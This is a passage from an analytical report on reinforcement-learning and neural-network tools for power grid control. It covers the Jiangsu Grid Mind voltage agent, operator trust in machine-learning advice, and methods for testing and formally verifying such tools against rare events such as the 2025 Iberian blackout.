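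The team then added random failures of one of four lines. After several hundred episodes, the agent usually needed fewer than two actions. In a final test on 10,000 new conditions with line failures, it did well except for a sudden drop in performance near episode 4,100. The drop was caused by a random action, which was possible because the team had left the exploration rate at 0.001 instead of zero. At that rate, an agent that acted every five minutes would take a random action about every three and a half days, so exploration would have to stop before such an agent controlled a real grid.

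The tests mainly showed that the method could learn a small, simplified problem, although the developers called the results "outstanding". Thayer and Overbye, who were not part of the project, tried reinforcement learning on models with up to 500 buses. They found it promising but concluded that it needed more research before it could consistently outperform conventional methods.

### What State Grid installed in Jiangsu

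In November 2019 the team installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company, where it exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes. The 2020 paper by Diao, Shi and colleagues gives results for the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines, and 12 generators at five power plants. The agent chose one voltage setpoint for each plant.

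Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots, about 60 per cent of the five-minute intervals in that period. The developers claim that the agent found valid controls for 99.41 per cent of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.64 per cent. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, it fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five.

About 43 snapshots must have had no valid control, but the agent failed to clear an existing violation in only five of them. In most of the others, the grid was presumably already within its voltage limits, and the agent either failed to reduce losses enough or caused a new problem. Causing a new problem would be the more serious failure for a controller with automatic authority.

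The split between training and test data also makes the results hard to interpret. The team added two more sets of the original snapshots, shuffled everything, and used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. If the extra sets were plain copies, about 96 per cent of the test snapshots also had a copy in the training data. Even without copies, a random split would put many test snapshots five minutes from a training snapshot. Testing on a later month would have been harder and more informative.

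The paper does not explicitly state whether the prototype sent its own commands. One sentence says the agent adjusts the generators' setpoints every five minutes, which could describe real control. The other evidence suggests that the prototype only calculated or recommended actions. The conclusion describes the results as numerical simulations in a real-time operating environment. The original design required human operators to verify each action first, and Shi and Wang's slides include the same step, labelled "Supervisor Verification".

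State Grid most likely installed an advisory tool, and the 3.64 per cent reduction was most likely calculated in the simulator rather than measured on the grid. The strongest evidence is a passage about future use, which describes a separate pilot, then under way, to apply the method "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. The developers would probably not have presented this smaller pilot as the next step if the 2019 prototype had already been sending commands to power plants.

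### How hard was the problem?

Five of the developers and a researcher at Columbia University examined the method more critically in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They used 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu, this time from January to March 2020, and set aside 1,000 for testing. Their agents had to remove voltage and line violations but did not have to reduce losses.

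Zhou and colleagues compared the trained agents with a program that tried random setpoints, up to 1,000 times for each case.

| Method | Unsolved test cases, out of 1,000 | Average actions per solved case |
|---|---|---|
| Random setpoints | 13 | 11.98 |
| Reinforcement learning with some randomness | 16 | 2.91 |
| Reinforcement learning with one fixed answer | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

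Random setpoints solved nearly every case in an average of about 12 tries. A computer could test 12 settings in a power-flow program and send only one that worked to the real grid. Success on 98 or 99 per cent of these cases is therefore not evidence of unusual skill. The trained agent's advantage is answering in one step, in less than 20 milliseconds according to Diao, Shi and colleagues, but that speed matters little if the next snapshot is five minutes away.

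The fixed-answer agent also failed to solve at least nine cases that random setpoints could solve. The other unsolved cases may have had no solution, because changing the plants' setpoints cannot correct every voltage problem.

The choice of reward determined whether training worked. With a reward of zero for success and a penalty for each violation, the agent never found a good policy. With a reward of 1 it needed 3,400 training steps, and with 80 or more it needed about 900. When the agent lost one point for every step, which should have encouraged it to finish quickly, training failed until the team gave it 1,000 points for success.

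Zhou and colleagues concluded that the agent learned mostly from its last, successful action. They therefore dropped reinforcement learning, collected about 20,000 successful actions from random trials and trained a network to imitate them. The network learned in three passes through the data and solved one more case in 1,000 than the fixed-answer agent. That difference is too small to establish that imitation is more accurate, but imitation was faster and needed no reward formula.

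### Tests with ISO New England

Di Shi later worked with staff from ISO New England, the system operator for six north-eastern states, to study questions that operators had raised. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on the 14-bus model, a synthetic 200-bus model of part of Illinois, and ISO New England's own detailed model, which has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers. The team merged buses that were joined only by breakers, which left about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. All the tests were simulations, although the title refers to real-world power systems.

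Shi and colleagues examined the effect of model fidelity, or how closely the training model matches the real grid. A line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, determines how power and voltage respond to a change, and system operators do not know every impedance exactly. The team trained agents on models with deliberate impedance errors and then tested them on accurate models. The errors ranged from 8 per cent on a single line to random errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction on every line. Each run had 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, and the team repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

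The agents still corrected the voltages, usually in one action, though they minimised losses less well. This result is useful because a real agent would also train on an imperfect model before acting on the real grid. But the errors were only in impedance, and the team reported this test only for the 14-bus and 200-bus models. A wrong breaker position in the model could matter more, because it changes which lines are connected.

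The team next studied changes in topology, meaning changes in how the grid is connected. On the 200-bus model, it disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines at random during 20,000 training and 10,000 test scenarios. On the New England model, it trained the agent on 20 selected failures of one or two elements, then tested it on ten new failures in 5,000 scenarios. The agent corrected the voltages in one action every time.

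That is the study's most impressive result, because the agent had not trained on those ten failures. But a network with 3,400 branches has almost 5.8 million possible pairs of branch failures. The 5,000 scenarios varied the loads and generation around ten failures, so they tested many operating conditions but few network layouts. Success on selected cases also can't be used to estimate how often the agent would fail on the others.

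The team also examined how much equipment the agent adjusted. Some transformers can change their voltage ratio in steps while in service, which wears out their switches. The 200-bus model had 17 of these. With no incentive to leave them alone, the agent adjusted all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. When the team added a reward for each one left unchanged, the agent adjusted fewer and still controlled the voltages, which means many of the earlier adjustments were unnecessary. A human operator would probably avoid these without being told to.

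The evidence supports the claim that the agents can solve a realistic simulated problem despite moderate errors, but not Shi and colleagues' broader conclusion that they are suitable for real grids. The study compares learning methods with one another but not with a conventional optimiser or the operators' existing procedures, so it does not show what ISO New England would gain from using them. The team lists incomplete data, changing system behaviour and reliability during disturbances as obstacles, and leaves extreme conditions, such as very high shares of renewable power, to future work.

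### Acting without approval

The Jiangsu capacitor pilot was designed to give a learned model automatic authority, but only to switch capacitors and reactors within one small zone. Diao, Shi and colleagues did not describe a fallback or report any results in their 2020 paper, so the paper shows what State Grid intended but not how well the pilot worked.

More recent assessments are cautious. In *Review and Prospect of Advanced Control Technologies for Digital Power Grid*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that reinforcement learning without physical constraints may choose actions that break limits. They see promise in software that decides and acts in a closed loop after a fault, but say that computing power, communications and algorithm reliability still limit its large-scale use. Four of the five authors work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, which has long experience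 of automatic wide-area damping. The German project for local grids described earlier had also demonstrated learned control only in simulation.

PNNL's HADREC project (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control) targets that faster problem. Grid Mind deals with steady voltages every five minutes, so a person could approve each action. In an emergency that develops within seconds, waiting for approval could make the control useless. HADREC would therefore need authority closer to that of a remedial action scheme, but without a fixed list linking each event to an action.

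A broader PNNL report suggests how difficult it would be to get that authority. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write that control-room staff have traditionally hesitated to accept new automation. They list six conditions for acceptance, including accuracy, round-the-clock maintenance and the ability to take manual control if a tool malfunctions. Manual control is simple to provide for Grid Mind, because an operator could freeze the setpoints and the generators' regulators would keep working. An operator could take manual control from an emergency controller only by disabling it beforehand.

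### Why voltage control is a likely first candidate

Voltage control suits a cautious trial because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a controller with authority over a few capacitors mainly affects its own area. A bad AGC signal affects frequency across the whole network. The voltage controller's actions are also usually reversible. A capacitor can return to its previous position within minutes, whereas customers notice immediately if a remedial action scheme disconnects them.

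A learned model could also fill a gap, because SCED leaves out voltage and the full alternating-current problem is hard to solve quickly. The model could propose setpoints, and a conventional power-flow program could check them before they took effect. Five minutes between actions is ample time for that check.

Bonneville's voltage scheme had already shown that utilities will accept automatic switching of capacitors and reactors based on wide-area measurements. That scheme did not need a learned model. A system operator considering Grid Mind would need evidence that it works better than written rules or an optimiser, and the published tests provide little.

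### Where the approach breaks

The approach fails when the grid runs out of reactive power. If every nearby generator is at its limit, new setpoints have no effect, and an operator has to start another plant, switch other equipment or disconnect customers. Shi and Wang left cases where reactive power is limited to future work. Zhou and colleagues found a fairly clear boundary in their data between solvable and unsolvable cases, which might allow software to recognise unsolvable cases and alert an operator, but they did not test such an alarm.

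Speed is another limit. The 2025 cascade in Spain and Portugal lasted about 90 seconds, so an agent that acts every five minutes might not have acted at all. Running it more often would not be enough, because the simulator it trained on omits what happens between steady states. An agent for fast events would have to train on a simulator that includes those changes, and its designers would need to ensure it did not work against the generators' regulators.

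Bad data can defeat the power-flow check, as it can with SCED, because the agent's setpoints will pass a check that uses the same wrong data. A voltage controller could guard against this by measuring the response to each small change and stopping if the voltages did not move as predicted. Bonneville's damping controller used a similar safeguard.

Frequent retraining would make the review problem described earlier especially hard here. In Jiangsu, three training processes ran in parallel and the team updated them twice a week, a rate of about 100 updates a year. Shi and colleagues trained an agent for the 200-bus model in only 25 minutes, so computing time need not limit retraining. But a review like the four-month one for remedial action schemes could not be finished before the next update.

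Researchers have yet to solve the general control problem, even in simulation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that universities built with the French system operator RTE and other grid companies, covers a wider range of tasks than voltage control. It found that current reinforcement-learning methods struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits. A controller for a whole region would face all of these difficulties, some of which a controller for a small voltage zone avoids.

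## Operators' trust in machine-learning advice

Keeping a learned model advisory is a safeguard only if the operator who approves its recommendations would notice a bad one. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An operator who approves everything lets all 50 through, while one who rejects everything avoids those errors but loses the 950 good recommendations. How well approval works therefore depends on both how much bad advice operators reject and how much good advice they accept. Researchers have mostly measured other things, such as trust, workload and speed.

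Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Under-reliance is the opposite, ignoring advice that would have helped. Operators can also lose situational awareness, meaning they no longer know what is happening on the grid, what it means or what is likely to happen next. This can develop even while every recommendation is correct, and it does the most harm when the tool fails.

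### How operators decide

Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* that American operators generally come from line and substation crews or from running reactors and power systems on naval vessels. Operators rely on experience, procedures and conversation with colleagues, whereas engineers tend to look for a precise numerical optimum.

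The psychologist Gary Klein developed a model of this kind of decision by studying firefighters. An experienced person recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one, which brings a likely action to mind. They imagine carrying it out, then act if the imagined result is good enough or think of another action if it isn't. Grid operators work in much the same way but also test the action in software such as the EMS's contingency simulation. They know without calculating that switching in a capacitor will raise the local voltage, but in unusual conditions they struggle to estimate by how much.

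Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, give an example in which the loss of one line would cut voltages to 0.80 per unit. The operator has 15 minutes to prepare the grid for that loss, looks for a nearby capacitor, finds none, and then requests that an offline generator be started. If the voltage would still be too low, the operator disconnects customers, which is always the last resort.

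Advice that fits this process should be easier to judge. It would identify the cause of the problem, use the operator's own names for the equipment and show the state of the grid after the recommended action. A breakdown of each input's contribution, such as SHAP produces, gives the operator little to test mentally.

### One engineer and a neural network

Wenskovitch and colleagues at PNNL studied ACAT, a recommender that advises on contingencies. Its corrective algorithm looks for a way to move the grid to a known stable state, and a neural network checks whether the proposed steps would cause new violations. The published insights came from one pilot participant, whom *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes as a research engineer with a PhD who had worked for several utilities and had control-room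 experience. Because engineers and operators differ, he was an imperfect substitute for a working operator.

He handled seven contingencies on a simulated 118-bus grid, with and without ACAT. The team recorded his time, the changes he made, any remaining violations, his heart rate and his answers to questionnaires. It assessed ACAT's advice only where doing so helped to explain his behaviour, so the pilot provides no error rate for the tool.

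In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. He trusted ACAT less because it identified equipment by bus number instead of substation name, so he had to translate its advice. It also recommended disconnecting customers too often and never suggested switching a line or starting an idle plant. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

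Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse, but some of it was sound judgement, since he resolved the scenarios without disconnecting anyone. The advice may have helped in one case. After a transformer failure, he took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without it, but his score for how much he changed the grid was half as high with ACAT. He had already solved that scenario once, so the lower score can't be attributed to ACAT alone.

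Practice also distorts the comparison of times. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, but in at least four of the seven he was faster on the later attempt. The difference between working with and without ACAT was not statistically significant.

His own checking was fallible too. In one scenario with ACAT, he found a solution on the study console that cleared every violation. When he applied it on the console that represented the real grid, he left out a step, confident that fewer actions would be enough, and violations remained. He gave himself the highest possible mark for performance in this and every other scenario.

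PNNL later tested a recommender of the same kind with operations engineering staff. In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) scored the size of the control changes that people made. By this measure, a person with the recommender did as well as or better than a person without it in 57 per cent of scenarios, and worse in the other 43 per cent. Adding a person to the recommender had a clearer benefit, since the two together beat the recommender alone in 83 per cent of scenarios.

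### Eight operators and good advice

The best evidence from working operators concerns GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding an overloaded line and choosing a remedy. All eight finished, four without help. Their average trust score was 69 out of 100.

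Three of the operators then used the tool freely for a few broader tasks. They reported almost no workload and gave it 92 out of 100 for usability. Two of the three had been among the best performers in the first round, so these scores may be somewhat flattering.

Viebahn and colleagues did not include a case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, so their study shows that operators can use the tool but not whether they would catch its mistakes. GridOptions also finds its plans by optimisation, so the results may not apply to a neural network that recommends a single action.

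The designers of GridOptions try to counter automation bias by showing operators several plans, with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because the operator has to choose instead of just accepting or rejecting. That seems plausible, but it fits awkwardly with Klein's model, in which experts under pressure consider one action at a time. The time available may explain the difference. GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead, which leaves time to compare plans, whereas an operator with 15 minutes may prefer one good option and a quick way to test it. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, accordingly propose different interface guidelines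 for different time frames.

### Faster responses and weaker awareness

The clearest sign that good advice can weaken awareness comes from a simulated chemical plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 graduate students in chemical engineering responded to failures such as a faulty pressure control. All of them had procedures on screen, and one group also had a panel that predicted failures, gave their likely cause and used reinforcement learning to suggest an exact control setting.

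On average, the group with the panel reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported less workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, the system increased situational awareness, but in the paper's comparison of the two groups, awareness was lower among those with the panel. Eye tracking showed that this group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures during critical alarms.

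Abbas and colleagues treated the suggestions as optimal, so the students had no wrong advice to catch. Students are also more likely than experienced operators to need help. In the group that had the panel, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced favoured the suggestions.

Trust ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. One student ignored the suggestions, failed, and still rated the system more trustworthy than a student who had followed them did. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 92 participants, in which people with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated their procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with AI support. How much people like a tool evidently doesn't reliably predict whether they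 use it or perform well with it.

### Why, what next and when to doubt it

Suppose a tool recommends switching in a capacitor to raise a substation's low voltage. It could show the reason for the recommendation, such as a nearby line being out of service. It could show the expected result, such as the voltage rising from 0.91 to 0.96 per unit with no new overloads. Or it could warn the operator when not to rely on it, perhaps because it has often been wrong with that line out. These explanations serve different purposes, and the evidence for each is uneven.

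The evidence for better decisions is weakest for explanations of why an action was chosen. In the chemical-plant experiment, students who found the system easier to understand also had better situational awareness, but this is a correlation. The panel showed the cause and the recommended setting together, so the faster responses may have come from the setting alone. In the ACAT pilot, Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency might not be enough to build trust and that the advice itself had to improve.

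A forecast of what will happen next fits the way operators already work. In GridOptions, operators can inspect the flows on individual lines under each plan before choosing one. The participant in PNNL's study used a simulator to check ACAT's proposals, and in the transformer case he made more checks and smaller changes. Neither study compared the same advice with and without the forecast, so they can't show how much it improved decisions. Forecasts also depend on working software. In the hardest ACAT scenario, the contingency simulation could not find a solution, so the participant had only the written procedures and, when it was available, ACAT.

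There is better evidence for warning operators when advice may be unreliable, though it does not yet show that these warnings improve their decisions. PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023) describes an algorithm that examined 124 events on the eastern North American grid and judged whether each was a generator malfunction. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and many of its errors involved complex power or frequency disturbances. After studying its results for a few hours, experts could predict its performance more accurately than its own confidence scores did.

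Knowing where an algorithm tends to fail could help people decide which of its answers to check. Suppose the algorithm got 95 of 100 simple events right but only 10 of 24 complex ones, for an overall accuracy of 85 per cent. Someone who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to doubt one answer more than another, but someone who knew the algorithm did worse on complex events could check just those 24 and find 14 of the 19 errors. PNNL measured how well people predicted the algorithm's errors but did not test whether operators with that knowledge made better decisions on the grid.

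Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar idea from researchers at the French system operator RTE, in which software alerts the operator ahead of time when its confidence in a proposed action is low. Too many alerts would be a problem, because people begin to ignore warnings that rarely matter.

### Whether approval becomes a habitual click

Critics of human approval argue that once a tool has been right hundreds of times in a row, checking its advice will seem pointless, and operators will eventually approve it out of habit. The TenneT recordings show how hard this would be to detect. Operators sometimes skipped the final step of opening a substation drawing because they already knew which switches to use, but a habit of not checking would look the same on the recording.

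In the ACAT pilot, by contrast, the participant checked a great deal and often ignored the advice. But he used an immature tool over three partial days, so the pilot is weak evidence of how he would treat a good one after a year.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Most of the 274 trials were in medicine. Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the effect of first using a tool from the effect of getting used to it, and measuring what happens when the tool is taken away.

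Suppose operators solve 80 of 100 hard cases without a tool, 90 when they first use it and 84 after a year. The tool initially helps them solve 10 more cases, but habituation reduces that gain by 6, leaving a lasting benefit of 4. If the tool then fails and the operators solve only 75 cases without it, they have also lost some of their earlier skill. A one-week trial would measure only the initial gain of 10. Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring all of these effects by giving some people the tool throughout, others not at all, and starting or stopping it at different times for the rest.

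Defenders of human approval reply that training, simulation drills and interface design can keep operators alert. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of air traffic controllers and trainees in the United Kingdom, gives this reply some support. It found that they adjusted their trust to local circumstances and drew on shared experience, rather than forming a single fixed judgement of whether to trust something. Grid operators could build similar experience of a tool's weak spots in a simulator, where a mistake does no damage.

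The most useful drill would mix wrong recommendations with right ones and record which ones operators reject. This would give only a rough estimate of how often operators miss errors, because one who caught all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Operators might also be more alert in a drill than on a quiet night shift. Regular practice without the tool would address the loss of skill.

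An interface could show the operator the result of a power-flow calculation before accepting an approval. This would catch some errors even if the operator had stopped looking closely, although the safeguard would then rely partly on the calculation rather than the operator. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that the AI4REALNET project has drawn up an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across power, rail and air traffic. The plan covers trust, workload and usability, and uses software to simulate failures and cyberattacks. Such tests could show whether operators notice when something has gone wrong, which the TenneT and chemical-plant studies did not examine.

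## Testing learned tools for rare and extreme events

Operators can learn a tool's weak spots only if someone has found them, and the most important ones may appear only in emergencies. Average accuracy does little to reveal them. A tool that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. Suppose the grid has five hour-long emergencies that year, and the tool is wrong throughout all five but right the rest of the time. It would make 60 bad recommendations and still be 99.94 per cent accurate. Another tool that handles every emergency correctly but makes harmless mistakes in 1 per cent of ordinary intervals would be only about 99 per cent accurate, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the tool that fails in every emergency.

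### How many events a test needs

There are too few emergencies to score the tool on them alone. If a tool fails in a fraction p of events, the probability that it gets through n independent events without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n events with no failures. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

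Showing that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 events therefore takes about 3,000 relevant events without a failure. At five a year, that is 600 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 events. Even a target of one failure in 20 takes 60 events, or 12 years.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the events are independent and that the tool stays the same. Twelve recommendations during one storm share a cause, so they count as little more than one event. Frequent retraining is a bigger problem. The Jiangsu voltage agent received about 100 updates a year, so at five emergencies a year, only about one version in 20 would be used in an emergency. Testers therefore have to create events artificially, search for failures or prove properties of the model directly.

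### Replay and simulated failures

In a replay, engineers feed the tool measurements from a past event and compare its output with what happened. This works well for a tool that only classifies events or ranks alarms, because its output would not have changed the recording. It works less well for a tool that controls equipment. Suppose an operator responded to a high voltage by connecting a reactor, and the tool would have lowered a power plant's setpoint instead. The rest of the recording shows a grid with the reactor connected, so engineers can't tell from it whether the tool's action would have worked. They need a simulator to test that action, and should first check that the simulator can reproduce the original event.

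A simulator can also generate failures that have never happened, as many as computing time allows. But a large set of scenarios can contain few different events. For example, the 5,000 new scenarios in the ISO New England evaluation by Shi and colleagues covered only ten contingencies. Treating the scenarios as 5,000 independent successes would give an upper bound of 0.06 per cent on the failure rate. For estimating the failure rate on other contingencies, the sample size is closer to ten, which raises the upper bound to about 26 per cent, and even that assumes the team picked the ten at random.

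### Searching for bad cases

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures with fewer simulations by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one hour out of 10,000, and a tool fails in 2 per cent of those hours and in no others. A million simulated hours chosen at random would produce about two failures. If testers instead simulate 10,000 hours, a hundredth as many, and give half of them the dangerous condition, they should see about 100 failures. They then weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which gives the correct overall rate of 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two in a million.

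The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. If a dangerous condition is ten times as common as the testers think, their estimate is ten times too low. If the tool also fails in a condition nobody thought to emphasise, they may miss that failure altogether.

Adversarial search uses an optimiser to find the inputs that make a tool do the most harm, without needing probabilities. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. Calculating the choice exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, so a fast approximation would be useful, but switching off the wrong lines could leave customers without power.

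The search varied each load by up to 25 per cent either way, along with each line's fire risk and the weight given to that risk. For every combination, the neural network chose the lines, and a simulated control room then redispatched the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. Chevalier and colleagues compared the search's worst case with the worst of 100 random samples on three grids with 14 to 118 buses, using four sizes of neural network on each. The search found more load shedding in all 12 comparisons, from 15 per cent more to 3.6 times as much, and took at most about half a minute.

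On the smallest grid, the search also found a bad case that an engineer might not have tried. It mostly raised active demand and lowered reactive demand, although high reactive demand usually goes with load shedding. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand led the neural network to switch off more lines.

A comparison with one hundred random samples is not demanding, and the team discarded those that its redispatch program could not solve, some of which might have been bad cases. Some of the load shedding may also have been the right choice, since the networks were balancing it against fire risk. The main limitation is that a search can find bad cases but cannot show that there are no worse ones. If it finds none, the tool may be safe or the optimiser may have got stuck.

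### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can have software check whether each new input resembles the training data, instead of trying to find every failure beforehand. If an input doesn't, the software warns the operator or hands control to a conventional method. A simple version checks whether each measurement is within the range seen in training. A better one also checks combinations of measurements, because high solar output and low demand may each appear in the training data but never together.

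The sensitivity of such a detector is hard to set. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary five-minute snapshots, it will produce about 1,050 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, against perhaps five real emergencies. A less sensitive detector will miss more of the emergencies. Some correct warnings will also look like false alarms to the operator, because an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a bad output.

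A detector also can't respond to anything missing from its inputs. For example, if a plant's owner has changed a protection setting, the measurements may look ordinary until the plant disconnects. A warning to a person is of little use if the event lasts seconds, so a fast control would need an automatic fallback.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every input in a defined range. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one verifier works. An engineer specifies the lowest and highest value of each input, and the software calculates a simple bound that the network's output can't cross. If the bound is within the safety limit, the whole range is safe. Otherwise, the software splits the range into smaller parts, where the bounds are tighter, and checks each one.

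A formula simpler than a neural network shows why splitting helps. Suppose a voltage is 1 + 0.2 × x × (1 − x) per unit, where x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the limit is 1.08. The true maximum is 1.05, but the software doesn't have that value. A crude bound uses the largest possible values of x and 1 − x, both of which are 1, and gives 1.20. Splitting the range in half lowers the bound to 1.10, which is still too high. Splitting it into quarters lowers the bound to 1.075, so four calculations are enough to prove that the voltage stays below the limit for every x from 0 to 1.

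A network that takes hundreds of loads as inputs can need far more splits than a computer can process in the time available. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) lists true, false and unknown as the three possible results within a time limit. An unknown result may mean only that the computer ran out of time, but it can't count as a pass.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for neural networks that approximate dispatch calculations, on grids of up to 300 buses. The guaranteed worst-case violations were up to ten times as large as those conventional testing had found. The worst cases were at the edges of the training range, and the team could reduce them by training the network on a wider range than it would face in use. This gives detectors a second purpose, to keep a tool within the range a proof covers.

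Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended the work to the full alternating-current problem and to a grid model with 793 buses, about two-thirds the size of ISO New England's model after simplification. Their network predicts the voltage at every bus, and a calculation then derives the line flows and generator outputs. They trained one version in the usual way and another with a penalty for its worst possible violations. The table shows, in per unit, how far each version could exceed the 793-bus grid's limits.

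| Quantity | Usual training: worst of 5,000 test cases | Usual training: proven bound | With penalty: worst of 5,000 test cases | With penalty: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |

The usual training does slightly better on all three measures in the test cases, but training with the penalty gives much better proven bounds. The bound of 53 times nominal voltage is absurdly high and probably reflects the difficulty of the calculation more than the network itself. The true worst case for the usual version lies somewhere between 0.01 and 53, and the tests can't narrow that range.

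Giraud and colleagues proved an upper bound on the violations on this grid, but it is still high. If the voltage limit is 1.05, a violation of 0.35 would mean 1.40, far too high for real equipment. They acknowledge that the bound may need to come down before widespread use. They suggest simply capping generator outputs at their limits, but operators can't do that with voltages and line flows across the grid. On a 57-bus grid, they proved that no line would exceed its limit. On the largest grid, the penalty also made the network's solutions match the active demand at individual buses less well, at 84.9 per cent instead of 89.5.

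The proofs cover loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal on a fixed grid layout, so they don't apply if a line fails or demand rises above nominal. They cover only steady states, which excludes the seconds after a disturbance. They also assume that the grid model is correct.

An alternative is to design the tool so that it can't produce a forbidden output. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes neural networks with a repair step that adjusts the raw output to meet the constraints. For example, if a network proposes 240 megawatts of generation for 250 megawatts of demand, a repair step could raise generation by 10 megawatts. The repair step removes the need to search for violations of the constraints it covers, but it doesn't protect against a constraint that is missing or wrong.

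### Evidence from shadow mode

Shadow mode, which Bonneville used before connecting its damping controller, tests a tool on live data without letting it act. The data arrive late, contain errors and sometimes stop, as they would in service. Grid conditions also occur at their natural rate, so testers don't have to guess how common each one is. A few months in shadow mode can therefore reveal crashes, stale inputs and frequent bad recommendations that a clean simulation would miss.

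Shadow mode collects evidence slowly because emergencies are rare. At five emergencies a year, a three-year trial covers only 15 events, and even with no failures the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 18 per cent. Fifty system operators running the same tool could collect 3,000 events in 12 years, but only if their grids were similar enough for success on one to count as evidence about another. If a network were trained separately on each grid, the operators would be testing 50 different tools, and their results could not simply be pooled.

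Like a replay, shadow mode does not show how the grid would respond to the tool, because each new measurement reflects what operators and existing controls did. A tool whose recommendations would make voltages slightly worse every five minutes would never receive those worse voltages as input, since operators or existing controls would have corrected the voltage before its next recommendation. Only a trial with real authority can test this, which is a reason to begin with a tight limit on what the tool can change, as Bonneville did in its first closed-loop test.

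### The Iberian blackout as a test case

The blackout of 28 April 2025 shows that these methods depend on what engineers know about their grid. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. A training set made from earlier European blackouts would have contained no such cascade, and a tool run in shadow mode until the day before would not have been tested on one.

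ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides that accompanied the final report, describes how the blackout unfolded. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French system operators had damped oscillations using a joint protocol. This reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each loss pushed the voltage up and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

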